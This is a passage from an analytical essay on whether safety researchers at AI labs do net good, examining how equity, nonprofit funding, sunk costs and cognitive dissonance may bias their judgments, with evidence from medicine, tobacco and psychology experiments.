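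This assumption is comfortable because it has no deadline. A researcher who loses an argument about one launch can stay to win the argument about the next. In the discussion under her post, Ellen asked why no lab researcher had blown the whistle. The commenter replied that current models weren't dangerous enough, and that people would sacrifice their jobs and even their freedom when someone was really risking the human race. Ellen thought that by then the companies would be too powerful to restrain. Either of them could be right, but the commenter's position lets a researcher postpone the test of their influence indefinitely. A researcher could guard against this by writing down which decision they expect to change, and by when.

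### What future safety work is worth

The value of b depends on discoveries that nobody has made. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't deceive or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the labs did some good by building strong models, because safety researchers needed something realistic to study.

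Suppose h is 10 and r is 0.5, so the work does good only if b is above 5. Someone who expects two more years of research to solve most of the alignment problem might put b at 8, while someone who expects the problem to take decades might put it at 2, since most of today's techniques would be obsolete or inadequate before they mattered. They would disagree about whether the work does good even if they agreed completely about the race.

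Experts disagree about this. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he doubts that anyone will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI's help. Gould and Bostock add that Amodei's proposals, in their present form, wouldn't provide an extra year or two anyway. Hubinger, who has good reason to hope that alignment research will succeed, says the field isn't clearly on track.

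A large future benefit is a convenient justification for anyone who wants to keep building AI, because no one can check it. The argument that better models teach researchers more could also justify carrying on at almost any date, since next year's models will nearly always be more informative than this year's. Amodei hasn't used it that way in 2026, and now wants to slow down and study the models that exist. People who campaign for a pause have the opposite incentive. They have reason to believe that technical research is hopeless, because that would make campaigning the only useful thing left to do and would mean that the researchers who declined to join them were wasting their time.

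### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it writing about how AI could cause a catastrophe. In November 2025 he publicly explained why he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. In his view, only the prospect of someone else building it could justify a company's attempt. He warned that people can easily misuse this reason, for instance when they mainly want to be part of the action.

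Carlsmith still judged Anthropic net positive in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. A frontier lab can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as running alignment research on the strongest models, showing the public how those models misbehave, and supporting regulation with the authority of a company that would have to obey it. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things and that they outweighed its part in speeding up the race. He felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic than with it.

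Carlsmith noted several weaknesses in this thought experiment. A fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would do if the company didn't exist, and some of them might do valuable safety work elsewhere. He also distrusted any story in which Anthropic does the right thing even though it would cripple its business. He wished he were more confident that the company did more good than harm, and that it would drop out of the race if that became the right choice.

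Carlsmith didn't think the decision to take the job depended on whether the company did good overall. A company can do harm overall while one of its employees does good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's total effect is −20 and a safety researcher there contributes 4 units of benefit and 1 of harm, after allowing for what a replacement would have done. Without that researcher, the lab's effect would be −23. Carlsmith thought people should start by assuming that working for an organisation strengthens whatever it already does, so a job at a harmful one is probably harmful too. But he thought the details of a particular role could outweigh this, and he named Hubinger among the people whose work at Anthropic seemed good to him. He thought it was a separate moral question whether it is permissible to work at a harmful organisation even when the results are good, and said he answered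 it partly by intuition.

Whether a company does good and whether a particular job there does good are separate questions, and critics who treat an answer to one as an answer to the other are mistaken. But separating the questions also makes a researcher's favourable view of their own job harder to change. Most of the public evidence concerns companies, such as their accidents, lobbying and broken promises. A researcher can accept all of it and still keep the job, because the evidence that would settle the second question is mostly about the researcher's own contribution and comes mainly from the researcher. Carlsmith, who would also receive equity if he stayed, named some conditions that would make him reconsider. One of them was the job preventing him from writing publicly about AI as much as he wanted, which he would consider a strong reason to leave.

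### The case that lab safety work does harm

Ellen reaches the opposite conclusion about technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and disagrees with Carlsmith about every term in the formula. Engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more outside systems. Ellen thinks safety researchers can't catch up by inventing general methods to contain all the resulting interactions, which would make b very small. Alignment techniques help the labs sell products, which raises h. Competition then makes the labs more commercial: DeepMind merged with Google Brain, OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable.

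The claim about complexity matters most, because if b is zero, the work can't have a positive net effect, whatever r is. It also has the least support in the post. Ellen asserts that general methods can't keep up, but even an incomplete method has some value if it catches failures that would otherwise hurt people. The commercial claims are easier to check, but they show only that the labs want to grow, which their safety staff already know.

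Ellen gives a more unusual answer to the replacement argument, preferring that "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs, because idealistic staff give the companies a good name and keep the wider safety community from opposing them. Most people on both sides assume that a less talented, less scrupulous replacement would make things worse. On Ellen's view, a good researcher's talent and reputation add to h. Whether that outweighs the work itself depends on how much the public and politicians care about who works at a lab, and Ellen offers no evidence on that.

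A staff member of 80,000 Hours, who signed as Benjamin, replied under the post. He wrote that the organisation disagreed that safety research at the labs was net harmful, and that it listed only roles consistent with its long article on the subject. Ellen responded by quoting the article, which said that slower progress on capabilities would probably be better, all else equal, but suggested that moving faster could keep less cautious projects out of the field. Ellen asked whether staff at three competing labs could all use that argument, and whether OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects.

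Those were good questions, because the article had offered a possibility about r rather than evidence. But 80,000 Hours had also told readers to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might be a huge force for harm, and had said that whether a lab job does good would vary with the person and the role. Ellen still objected that many people go straight to the job board and never read the article. 80,000 Hours had already removed one listing that Ellen flagged, a software engineering job that looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. Ellen suggested that every lab listing also include a link to 80,000 Hours' advice on limiting the downsides, just above the button that takes readers to the job.

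## Salary, equity and funding

When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, his offer included equity that would vest only if he stayed long enough. A year later Anthropic went public at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, as Canelakes reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). Many of the people who judge whether Anthropic's safety work does good now own millions of dollars' worth of its shares.

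### What lab staff hold

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Their shares were worth an estimated $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million per employee, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The average is misleading because early hires hold far more than recent ones. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is about half the staff, the typical employee probably holds around $10 million.

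Much of this wealth comes from options, which let an employee buy a share at a fixed price. Cameron found in Anthropic's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, so the average option was worth about $80 when the shares sold for $83.

Equity also makes up most of current pay at Anthropic and at OpenAI's British subsidiary. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, which Kabir (2026) calculates as about $107,000 per employee per month in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. Equity awards made up $1.1 billion of that, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). The OpenAI subsidiary's 2025 accounts show pay of about £2.3 million per employee, nearly two-thirds of it in equity, according to *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (东方财富网, 2026). None of these figures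 separates safety researchers from other staff.

Employees can't sell all their vested shares straight away. Fore reports that Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Pollard writes in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, their wealth rises and falls with the share price. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, so an employee with 100,000 of them lost nearly $2.4 million on paper.

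OpenAI hasn't listed its shares yet. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in October that people expected it to do so in 2027. But staff can already sell some of their shares after holding them for two years, and in October 2025 about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion worth. About 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). The following August, OpenAI bought back almost $7 billion more from current and former staff, as Darth Sahara reports in *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (2026).

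About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate that the staff's pledges come to about $23 billion and that, at $95 a share, the company's match would add about $53 billion.

### What changing their mind would cost

An employee who leaves normally keeps the equity that has vested and loses the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety researcher has $6 million in vested shares and $4 million due to vest over the next two years. A researcher who decides that the work does harm and resigns loses the $4 million, plus or minus the difference in salary at the next job. Jacob Coxon gave up equity by resigning from Anthropic. OpenAI's old exit agreements put even vested equity at risk.

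The $6 million in vested shares falls in value if the company delays a profitable model or regulators impose expensive limits, whether or not the researcher still works there. Vested shares could therefore bias someone's view of whether a model is safe to release, while unvested shares could bias their view of whether to stay.

A co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up whose founders openly want to speed up AI, has argued online that people overestimate how much money shapes beliefs about AI. He pointed out that many billionaires support higher taxes, which makes sense because one person's support hardly affects their own tax bill. By the same reasoning, an employee could conclude that their lab does harm, keep the job and lose no money.

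The financial pressure to conclude that the work does no harm is therefore strongest for conscientious researchers, because they would feel obliged to resign, and lose the $4 million, if they found that it did. A researcher who would never resign over harm can look at the evidence without worrying about the money.

Wealth can also make people freer to leave. Someone with $100 million in vested shares can afford to give up almost any salary, and founders have traditionally stopped staff from cashing out early for fear that they would lose the urge to work. Recent hires whose equity is nearly all unvested probably have the most to lose relative to what they already have, and their doubts about joining are also the freshest.

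### Money and conclusions in medicine and tobacco

There is no good measurement of how equity affects AI researchers' beliefs about their own work. Medicine has a much longer record of comparing company-funded studies with other studies.

Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) summarised that record in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. They collected 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by source of funding. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At that second ratio, if half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of the industry-funded ones would.

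A company could produce that gap without changing any scientist's mind. It could pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, test its product against a weak dose of a rival, choose investigators whose earlier trials favoured its products, or leave its failures unpublished. Lundh and colleagues found no sign that industry trials were worse on most standard measures of quality, so a careful reader of a single trial might see nothing wrong. But they also found that the conclusions of industry studies agreed with the studies' own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. Testing a promising drug explains good results, but not a conclusion more favourable than those results justify.

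Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared one newer antipsychotic with another. In 90% of the company-funded trials, the sponsor's own drug came out ahead, so trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. The quality of the drugs can't explain this. The frontier labs disagree in a similar way, since each thinks it is the one to trust with the technology.

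The gap was much larger in research on passive smoking. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with ten of the 75 by other authors (13%). The odds of that conclusion were therefore 29 to 2 in the first group and 10 to 65 in the second. After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, date and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero estimated that the odds were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties, though the sample was small and the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about 16 to 476. No other factor they examined predicted the conclusion.

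Those ten reviews by authors without ties show that a tobacco company could find scientists who already agreed with it. If 13 of 100 scientists sincerely think passive smoking is harmless, and the industry reads their papers and pays only those 13 to write more, then every author with tobacco money finds no harm and every author without it finds harm, though nobody has changed their mind. Selection could therefore, in principle, produce the whole sevenfold gap. It probably didn't act alone, since the forensic psychologists who read the same facts gave the same defendant different scores depending on which side they thought had hired them.

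A safety researcher's judgment of their own work is more like a review article than a drug trial, because the researcher has to weigh many kinds of evidence with no agreed method and no clear outcome to check the judgment against. However, the tobacco industry wanted a particular conclusion and looked for people who would write it, whereas labs hire safety researchers mainly for technical work and have little reason to ask them for a published opinion on whether that work does good. The sevenfold figure therefore shouldn't be applied to AI. But in AI, too, we could find a large gap between insiders and outsiders without knowing how much of it money caused.

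### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

Carlsmith raised the problem himself in the post announcing his move to Anthropic. He planned to arrange his life so that he would be comfortable if he left or if the company's shares lost their value, and he admitted that some risk of distortion remained.

In the comments, a reader asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity at all, given that he was going to help design Claude's character. The reader thought someone in such a role should first make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by concluding that further training or deployment was unsafe. The reader also thought that people with influence over a lab's risk assessments would ideally sell their shares in other AI companies, but that shares in their own employer were much worse because staff have far more influence over that company's value.

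An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that the equity barely affected his decisions and that he could do a lot of good by giving the money away. He had found it easy to pledge half of it to charity. He couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. He admitted that other things biased him, including his stable, high-status job, the pleasure of inside knowledge and his reluctance to hurt people's feelings. He thought his social surroundings mattered far more than the equity, and guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affected a person's views on these questions at least ten times as much.

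Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. The employee agreed that outsiders could reasonably doubt him, but still thought he was justified in believing that money didn't affect him.

The objection is right that failing to notice an influence is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose that people whose equity doesn't influence them never notice an influence, and that people whose equity does influence them fail to notice it 80% of the time. Noticing nothing is then only 1.25 times as likely without an influence as with one. An employee who thought there was a 50% chance that his equity didn't influence him should raise that to about 56%. The 80% is invented, but the experiments on memory and on arguing an assigned side suggest that the true figure is high. The employee's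 belief that his friends and colleagues influence him more than his equity does also comes from introspection, so it should get similarly little weight.

His argument about charity was better. He wanted his pledged shares to do well because the money would go to causes he cared about, but his colleagues' much larger holdings would mostly support similar causes. Even without any shares of his own, he would have had about 99% of the same charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks giving up his equity would make him impartial. It also means that the conflict of interest extends beyond him to anyone who hopes Anthropic's wealth will fund causes they support.

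One participant accepted that colleagues might distort people's judgment more than equity does, but still concluded that lab staff should turn down the equity and also have an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of the people around them. That seems sensible, because even a small bias is worth removing if doing so is easy, and signing a form to refuse shares is easier than resisting the influence of friends. But the employee saw a significant downside to refusing, since he thought the money could do a great deal of good.

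Others discussed how equity affects a speaker's credibility. A shareholder who calls for expensive caution argues against their own interest, which ought to make them more convincing. It may do so inside the company, where colleagues hold the same shares and know what the proposal would cost them. Outsiders often can't tell what would be good for the company, and many already believe that labs talk about extinction to help sell their products.

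In his reply, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, particularly for senior leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. He also distinguished two problems that are often both called "bias". Equity might distort his beliefs about what is safe, and even if his beliefs were accurate, the best outcome for a shareholder might not be the best for the world. He added that refusing equity wouldn't remove every financial motive, because people on a cash salary may also avoid annoying their employer.

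Against this, he said there was too much money at stake to turn down casually. He might donate some of it, but he also wanted security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He openly said that some of these reasons weren't altruistic. He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. If labs kept paying in equity and only safety staff felt obliged to refuse it, safety staff would earn far less than colleagues doing capabilities research. Strong researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose capabilities research.

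He decided to accept the equity for now, keep discussing it with friends and colleagues, and give it up later if his role or his view of the costs changed. His candour makes it easier for outsiders to judge him. Postponing the decision is the weak point, because by the time he reconsiders, he will have more to give up, and many of the people advising him will be colleagues who made the same choice. In the lawsuit experiments, people judged the evidence more fairly if they did so before learning which side they were on. If he wrote down a condition for selling before the shares vest, such as a particular level of influence over release decisions, it would be harder to reinterpret.

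### Nonprofits that depend on alarm

Critics of the labs can also have a financial interest in their conclusions. When the founders of Mechanize published an essay disputing the case that AI will kill everyone, one reader suspected motivated reasoning because they stood to make a fortune from AI. Another commenter made the same accusation against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence would very probably destroy humanity. MIRI was paying its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, $600,000 a year and its president, Nate Soares, $235,000. The commenter said that if they announced that the risk was extremely low, donations would probably stop and both would lose their jobs. The commenter added that their skills were hard to use elsewhere, while engineers at Mechanize could switch to safety work.

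Several people replied that these salaries were modest for the AI industry. One put the starting salary of a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies dangerous capabilities, at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in equity. Soares had been a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could probably earn more by going back to industry. If Mechanize succeeded, one of its founders would probably become a billionaire.

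The reply is persuasive because a salary biases someone only to the extent that it depends on their answer. If a researcher earns $235,000 for saying that AI is deadly and could earn $600,000 at a lab for saying that it is manageable, the researcher has a financial incentive to give the lab's answer. That may well describe Soares, but it doesn't describe everyone at such organisations. One commenter noted that only people with a good chance of a comparable job at an AI company give anything up by staying out, and that the pay is very high compared with other research jobs considered altruistic. A fundraiser or writer at a campaign group may have no lucrative alternative and a great deal to lose if donors stop worrying.

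Yudkowsky answered the charge by saying that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from his MIRI salary, partly so that he would have enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. He also said he had sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice and kept his financial support. In 2001 he told its main backer, who was paying for rapid work on AI capabilities, that alignment might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that technical alignment research wouldn't finish in time, and MIRI shifted mostly to warning the world.

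The gift is a sensible precaution, because he keeps it whatever he concludes. His history is less reassuring. Both changes made MIRI more alarmed about AI, so they show that donors will keep supporting him when he becomes more alarmed, but the accusation was about what they would do if he became less alarmed. One of his defenders thought donors who shared his general outlook would stay even then, provided he found a subtler alignment problem to work on, but nobody has tested this.

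Yudkowsky's supporters and the Mechanize co-founder used the same defence, that the views came before the money. Yudkowsky was warning about AI when he earned very little, and the co-founder had written hundreds of comments and posts sceptical of AI risk, going back to at least 2023, before he thought of starting a company. This is good evidence that money didn't create either man's belief, but much weaker evidence that money isn't helping to sustain it now. Someone can reach a conclusion honestly, build an income on it, and then stand to lose that income if they change their mind.

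Donors also select researchers by their views, much as a tobacco company could have done. A donor who fears extinction funds researchers who already fear it, and those researchers can then hire staff and publish more. Agreement among MIRI's employees is therefore about as uninformative as agreement among an AI lab's employees.

The labs' new wealth further complicates the nonprofits' position. Pollard describes charities competing for a share of what Anthropic's employees will give away, and reports that some observers expect the most money to go to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Many AI safety nonprofits have ties to that movement. One of its main funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith used to work. Dustin Moskovitz, who created the funder with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an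 early investor in Anthropic.

A safety nonprofit may soon depend on donors who want to hear that AI is dangerous but would rather not hear that their own lab adds to the danger. Such a group could easily publish frightening research about superintelligence and call for regulation without asking whether safety work at labs does harm. Whether this happens will depend on how concentrated the funding is. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

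### Cash, divestment and pledges

The table shows what the usual remedies would change for the researcher with $6 million in vested shares and $4 million still to vest. Its middle column counts only the unvested equity, or whatever replaces it, and ignores pay at the next job.

| Arrangement | Cost of resigning now | Personal loss if the shares fall 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $4 million | $1 million |
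| Researcher sells the vested shares | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| Researcher irrevocably pledges half of the vested shares | $4 million | $0.7 million |
| Lab pays cash in place of the unvested shares, over the same two years | $4 million | $0.6 million |
| Lab lets all the shares vest at once | nothing | $1 million |

Selling shares, pledging them and taking pay in cash all weaken a researcher's interest in the share price, so these measures suit people who test models or advise on releases. But a researcher who decides the job does harm and leaves would still lose their income. To avoid that loss, they need money that arrives whatever they decide, as Yudkowsky's gift did. Labs have a reason not to offer it, since they use vesting to keep staff.

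Anthropic could afford to pay its safety researchers in cash. Equity awards for the whole company cost it $1.1 billion in the third quarter, and it had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But researchers paid only in cash would miss any later rise in the share price. An employee with options to buy shares at $2.91 has done far better than one who took the same value in cash on the day of the award, so a lab that offered safety staff only cash might struggle to hire them. Extra cash could compensate them for the gains they would expect to miss, without giving them a reason to want the share price to rise.

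Owners can easily divest their shares once the rules allow a sale, but until then they have a reason to want the price to be high when they can sell. Another option is to donate the shares. A spokesperson for Tuna and Moskovitz told the *New York Times* that they had transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The transfer removes their personal gain, but they may still want the nonprofit to have more money to spend.

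Pledges have the same limitation, and matching makes it worse. An employee who pledges $1 million in shares with a three-to-one match sends $4 million to charity. If the share price doubles, the charity gets $8 million. An employee who cares more about charity than about personal wealth could therefore want the company to succeed even more after pledging. Pledges also vary in how binding they are. The Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post said that his was legally binding, and that he had considered committing all of his equity irrevocably, mainly so that outsiders could see that somebody at the company was free of this bias. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the company's filings call these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes reports.

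A company can also let researchers keep their equity, which avoids the hiring problem, and give the important decisions to people who own no shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose "financially disinterested trustees" generally have the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. But the trustees still learn about the risks largely from employees who hold shares, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, people with a financial stake could still control the decisions that would cost shareholders most.

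### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest and most common remedy. Hubinger, for example, reminded forum readers that he works at Anthropic. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effects of disclosure in an experiment with jars of coins.

One group of students, the estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money was in it, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who could examine the jars up close, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about the second group's conflict of interest.

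Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. Their estimates were less accurate than those of estimators who didn't know, and they earned less money, while their advisers earned more.

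Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may inflate their advice because they feel a warning makes exaggeration fair, or to offset the discount they expect estimators to apply. Estimators knew from the warning which way to adjust but not how far. Someone who reads "I work at Anthropic" is in the same position, because they don't learn whether the writer holds $200,000 or $200 million in shares, how much has vested, or what the writer thought before joining.

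Unlike those advisers, AI researchers have reputations to protect and make arguments that readers can often check, and few of them deliberately inflate estimates for money. Hiding the conflict of interest would also do little good, since most readers can find out where a researcher works. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that disclosure doesn't solve the problem than that researchers shouldn't disclose.

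Disclosure can work better when people are free to avoid the conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could decline a conflict, and knew they would have to disclose it, often declined it so that they could report having none. Lab staff rarely have this choice because equity is a standard part of the offer. If labs let safety researchers take the equivalent in cash and published who had done so, researchers would have something to gain by refusing the shares.

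## Identity, sunk costs and colleagues

A safety researcher who gave up all their equity would still have a career to defend and friends who built their careers on the same work. Yoshua Bengio hardly mentions money when he describes his own motivated reasoning in an October 2026 letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. He writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings that they were building something unsafe. He couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, so he ended up "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find the fixes in time. When ChatGPT came out, he could no longer keep this up and decided to devote his life to reducing the risks.

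Bengio is describing his past thinking from memory. He now holds the opposite view and wants his readers to change their minds as he did. Once a person has rejected a belief, it is easy to look back and see only bad reasons for having held it. Bengio also writes that he and many others in the field had underestimated how advanced AI was. He changed his mind when a new system showed him that he was wrong, as an unbiased person would have done. His account therefore fits an honest mistake about as well as it fits motivated reasoning. It can't have been pleasant to write, though, which is some reason to believe it.

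Bengio has a new life's work, the nonprofit LawZero, and says he has "never been more confident" that there is a path to AI that stays under human control. He may have excellent technical reasons, but he would find that belief painful to give up, much as he once found it painful to doubt deep learning.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, said in May 2023 that he regretted his life's work because people could misuse it. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't, as Fortune (2023) reports. That may well be true, since other people were also trying to make neural networks work. But Hinton had just left Google and no longer needed a reason to carry on, so he was using the replacement argument to feel better about work he had already done. Resigning doesn't make researchers neutral about their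 past work, because they are still the people who did it.

### Years already spent

An interpretability researcher who has spent ten years in the field can't get those years back. Economists call them a sunk cost and say they shouldn't affect what the researcher does next. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether people ignore sunk costs.

Arkes and Blumer arranged for a university theatre to sell season tickets to the first 60 people who asked for one, randomly charging each person the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. They left out six people who had come as couples, then counted the ticket stubs after each play. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly.

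The groups had fewer than 20 people each, and the result only just passed a lenient statistical test. The $7 discount also reduced attendance no more than the $2 discount, which is odd if people were trying to get their money's worth. Perhaps any discount made the plays seem less worth seeing. Even if the effect was real, it faded after six months. That should reassure a researcher whose main investment was a doctorate long ago, but most researchers put in more time every week, so the effect may not fade for them.

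Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that does the same thing but is faster and cheaper. Of 48 students, 41 would have paid to finish their own plane. In another version, the company had spent nothing yet, and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to develop such a plane despite the rival's better one. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

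In another version, the students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among those who had already invested and 34% among those who hadn't. That gap of 7 percentage points is about as large as the one between debaters who had just prepared opposite sides. This version bears most directly on safety researchers, because someone who says "my work does good" is also giving an estimate, whatever they decide to do about it.

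People may stay on a project because of what they have already invested, rather than because they overestimate its chances of success. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told some participants exactly how likely a project was to succeed, which discouraged wishful estimates. Those participants were still more willing to continue if they had already invested. A researcher could therefore stay on a project because of the years already spent on it while judging its prospects quite accurately, or could decide to stay and become optimistic afterwards.

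Arkes and Blumer think people carry on with a failing project because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted their money. A safety researcher who concludes that their work is net negative has to admit that doing nothing would have been better, which is worse than admitting waste.

Knowing about the sunk cost fallacy doesn't seem to help people avoid it much. Arkes and Blumer asked students which of two ski trips they would take if they had already paid $100 for one and $50 for the other, and expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of the 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that term, 20 chose the $100 trip, compared with 22 of the 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. AI researchers who can name the fallacy may be no better at avoiding it than those who can't.

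Sunk costs may sway people a little less when the project isn't their own. When the story was about "Acme Airlines" instead of the student's own company, 64% wanted to finish the plane, down from 85%. But a similar change to the ski question made no clear difference, and Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion.

### Responsibility for a bad decision

The psychologist Barry Staw had studied personal responsibility more directly in 1976, in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. Business students played an executive who had $10 million of research money to give to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned whether that division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Other students made only the second decision, after reading that a previous executive had made the first. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million, while the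 other groups gave the previously chosen division roughly $8 million to $9 million. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

If Staw's finding is sound, the founder of a safety team should be slower to give up on it than someone who joined later, and slowest when things are going badly. But the finding hasn't held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the study with 365 people and found no escalation; participants put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported Staw. In *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results both added to escalation, but participants also escalated without them. Staw's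 experiment is therefore weak evidence that founders are more biased than recent hires, though they may well be.

### When persistence makes sense

Arkes and Blumer cite the management researchers Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf, who pointed out that many decisions that look like throwing good money after bad are reasonable. Someone who has waited 20 minutes for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because the bus is probably closer than it was. Similarly, a research project that needs one more month may be worth finishing even if nobody would start it again from the beginning.

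Experience also makes people better at their jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interpretability researcher does 5 units of good a year and would do only 2 as a beginner in AI policy. The researcher should stay. The researcher's ten years of experience matter here only because the skills gained are useful now.

Skill makes the effect of someone's work larger, but it doesn't determine whether that effect is good or bad. If interpretability research mostly helps the labs build stronger models, an expert does more harm than a beginner. Someone who says "I'm far more productive here than I would be anywhere else" may have shown that leaving would waste a rare ability, but not that the work does good. Researchers often need both claims to justify staying, and they can easily mistake evidence that they are productive for evidence that their work does good.

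To separate skill from sunk cost, a researcher can ask whether a stranger with the same abilities but no history at the lab should take the job today. Any good reason for the researcher to stay is also a reason for the stranger to accept, except for a few that depend on the researcher's own situation, such as a half-finished project or the trust of particular colleagues. If the stranger should turn the job down and those exceptions don't justify staying, the researcher is probably staying because of sunk costs.

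### Low pay and inner justification

Bengio describes his state of mind when ChatGPT came out as "cognitive dissonance". The term comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed that people feel uncomfortable when they hold beliefs that clash with each other or with what they have done, and that they may relieve the discomfort by changing a belief. He and James Carlsmith suggested a rough formula in which the amount of dissonance depends on

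D / (D + C)

Here D stands for all the thoughts that clash with an action and C for all those that support it. Suppose a researcher's doubts about a job add up to a D of 4. If the pay is poor and C is only 1, the ratio D/(D + C) is 0.8. If the pay is high and C is 12, the ratio falls to 0.25. The badly paid researcher has more need to believe in the work than the well-paid one, who can explain the job by pointing to the money.

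Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested this idea on male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, then another half hour turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 (a lot of money at the time) to tell the next participant, a woman secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. Later, an interviewer who didn't know what the students had been paid asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5.

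Students who were not asked to lie gave an average rating of −0.45, those paid $20 to lie gave −0.05, and those paid $1 gave +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that the smaller reward had changed opinions more because students who had lied for $1 had no good excuse for it.

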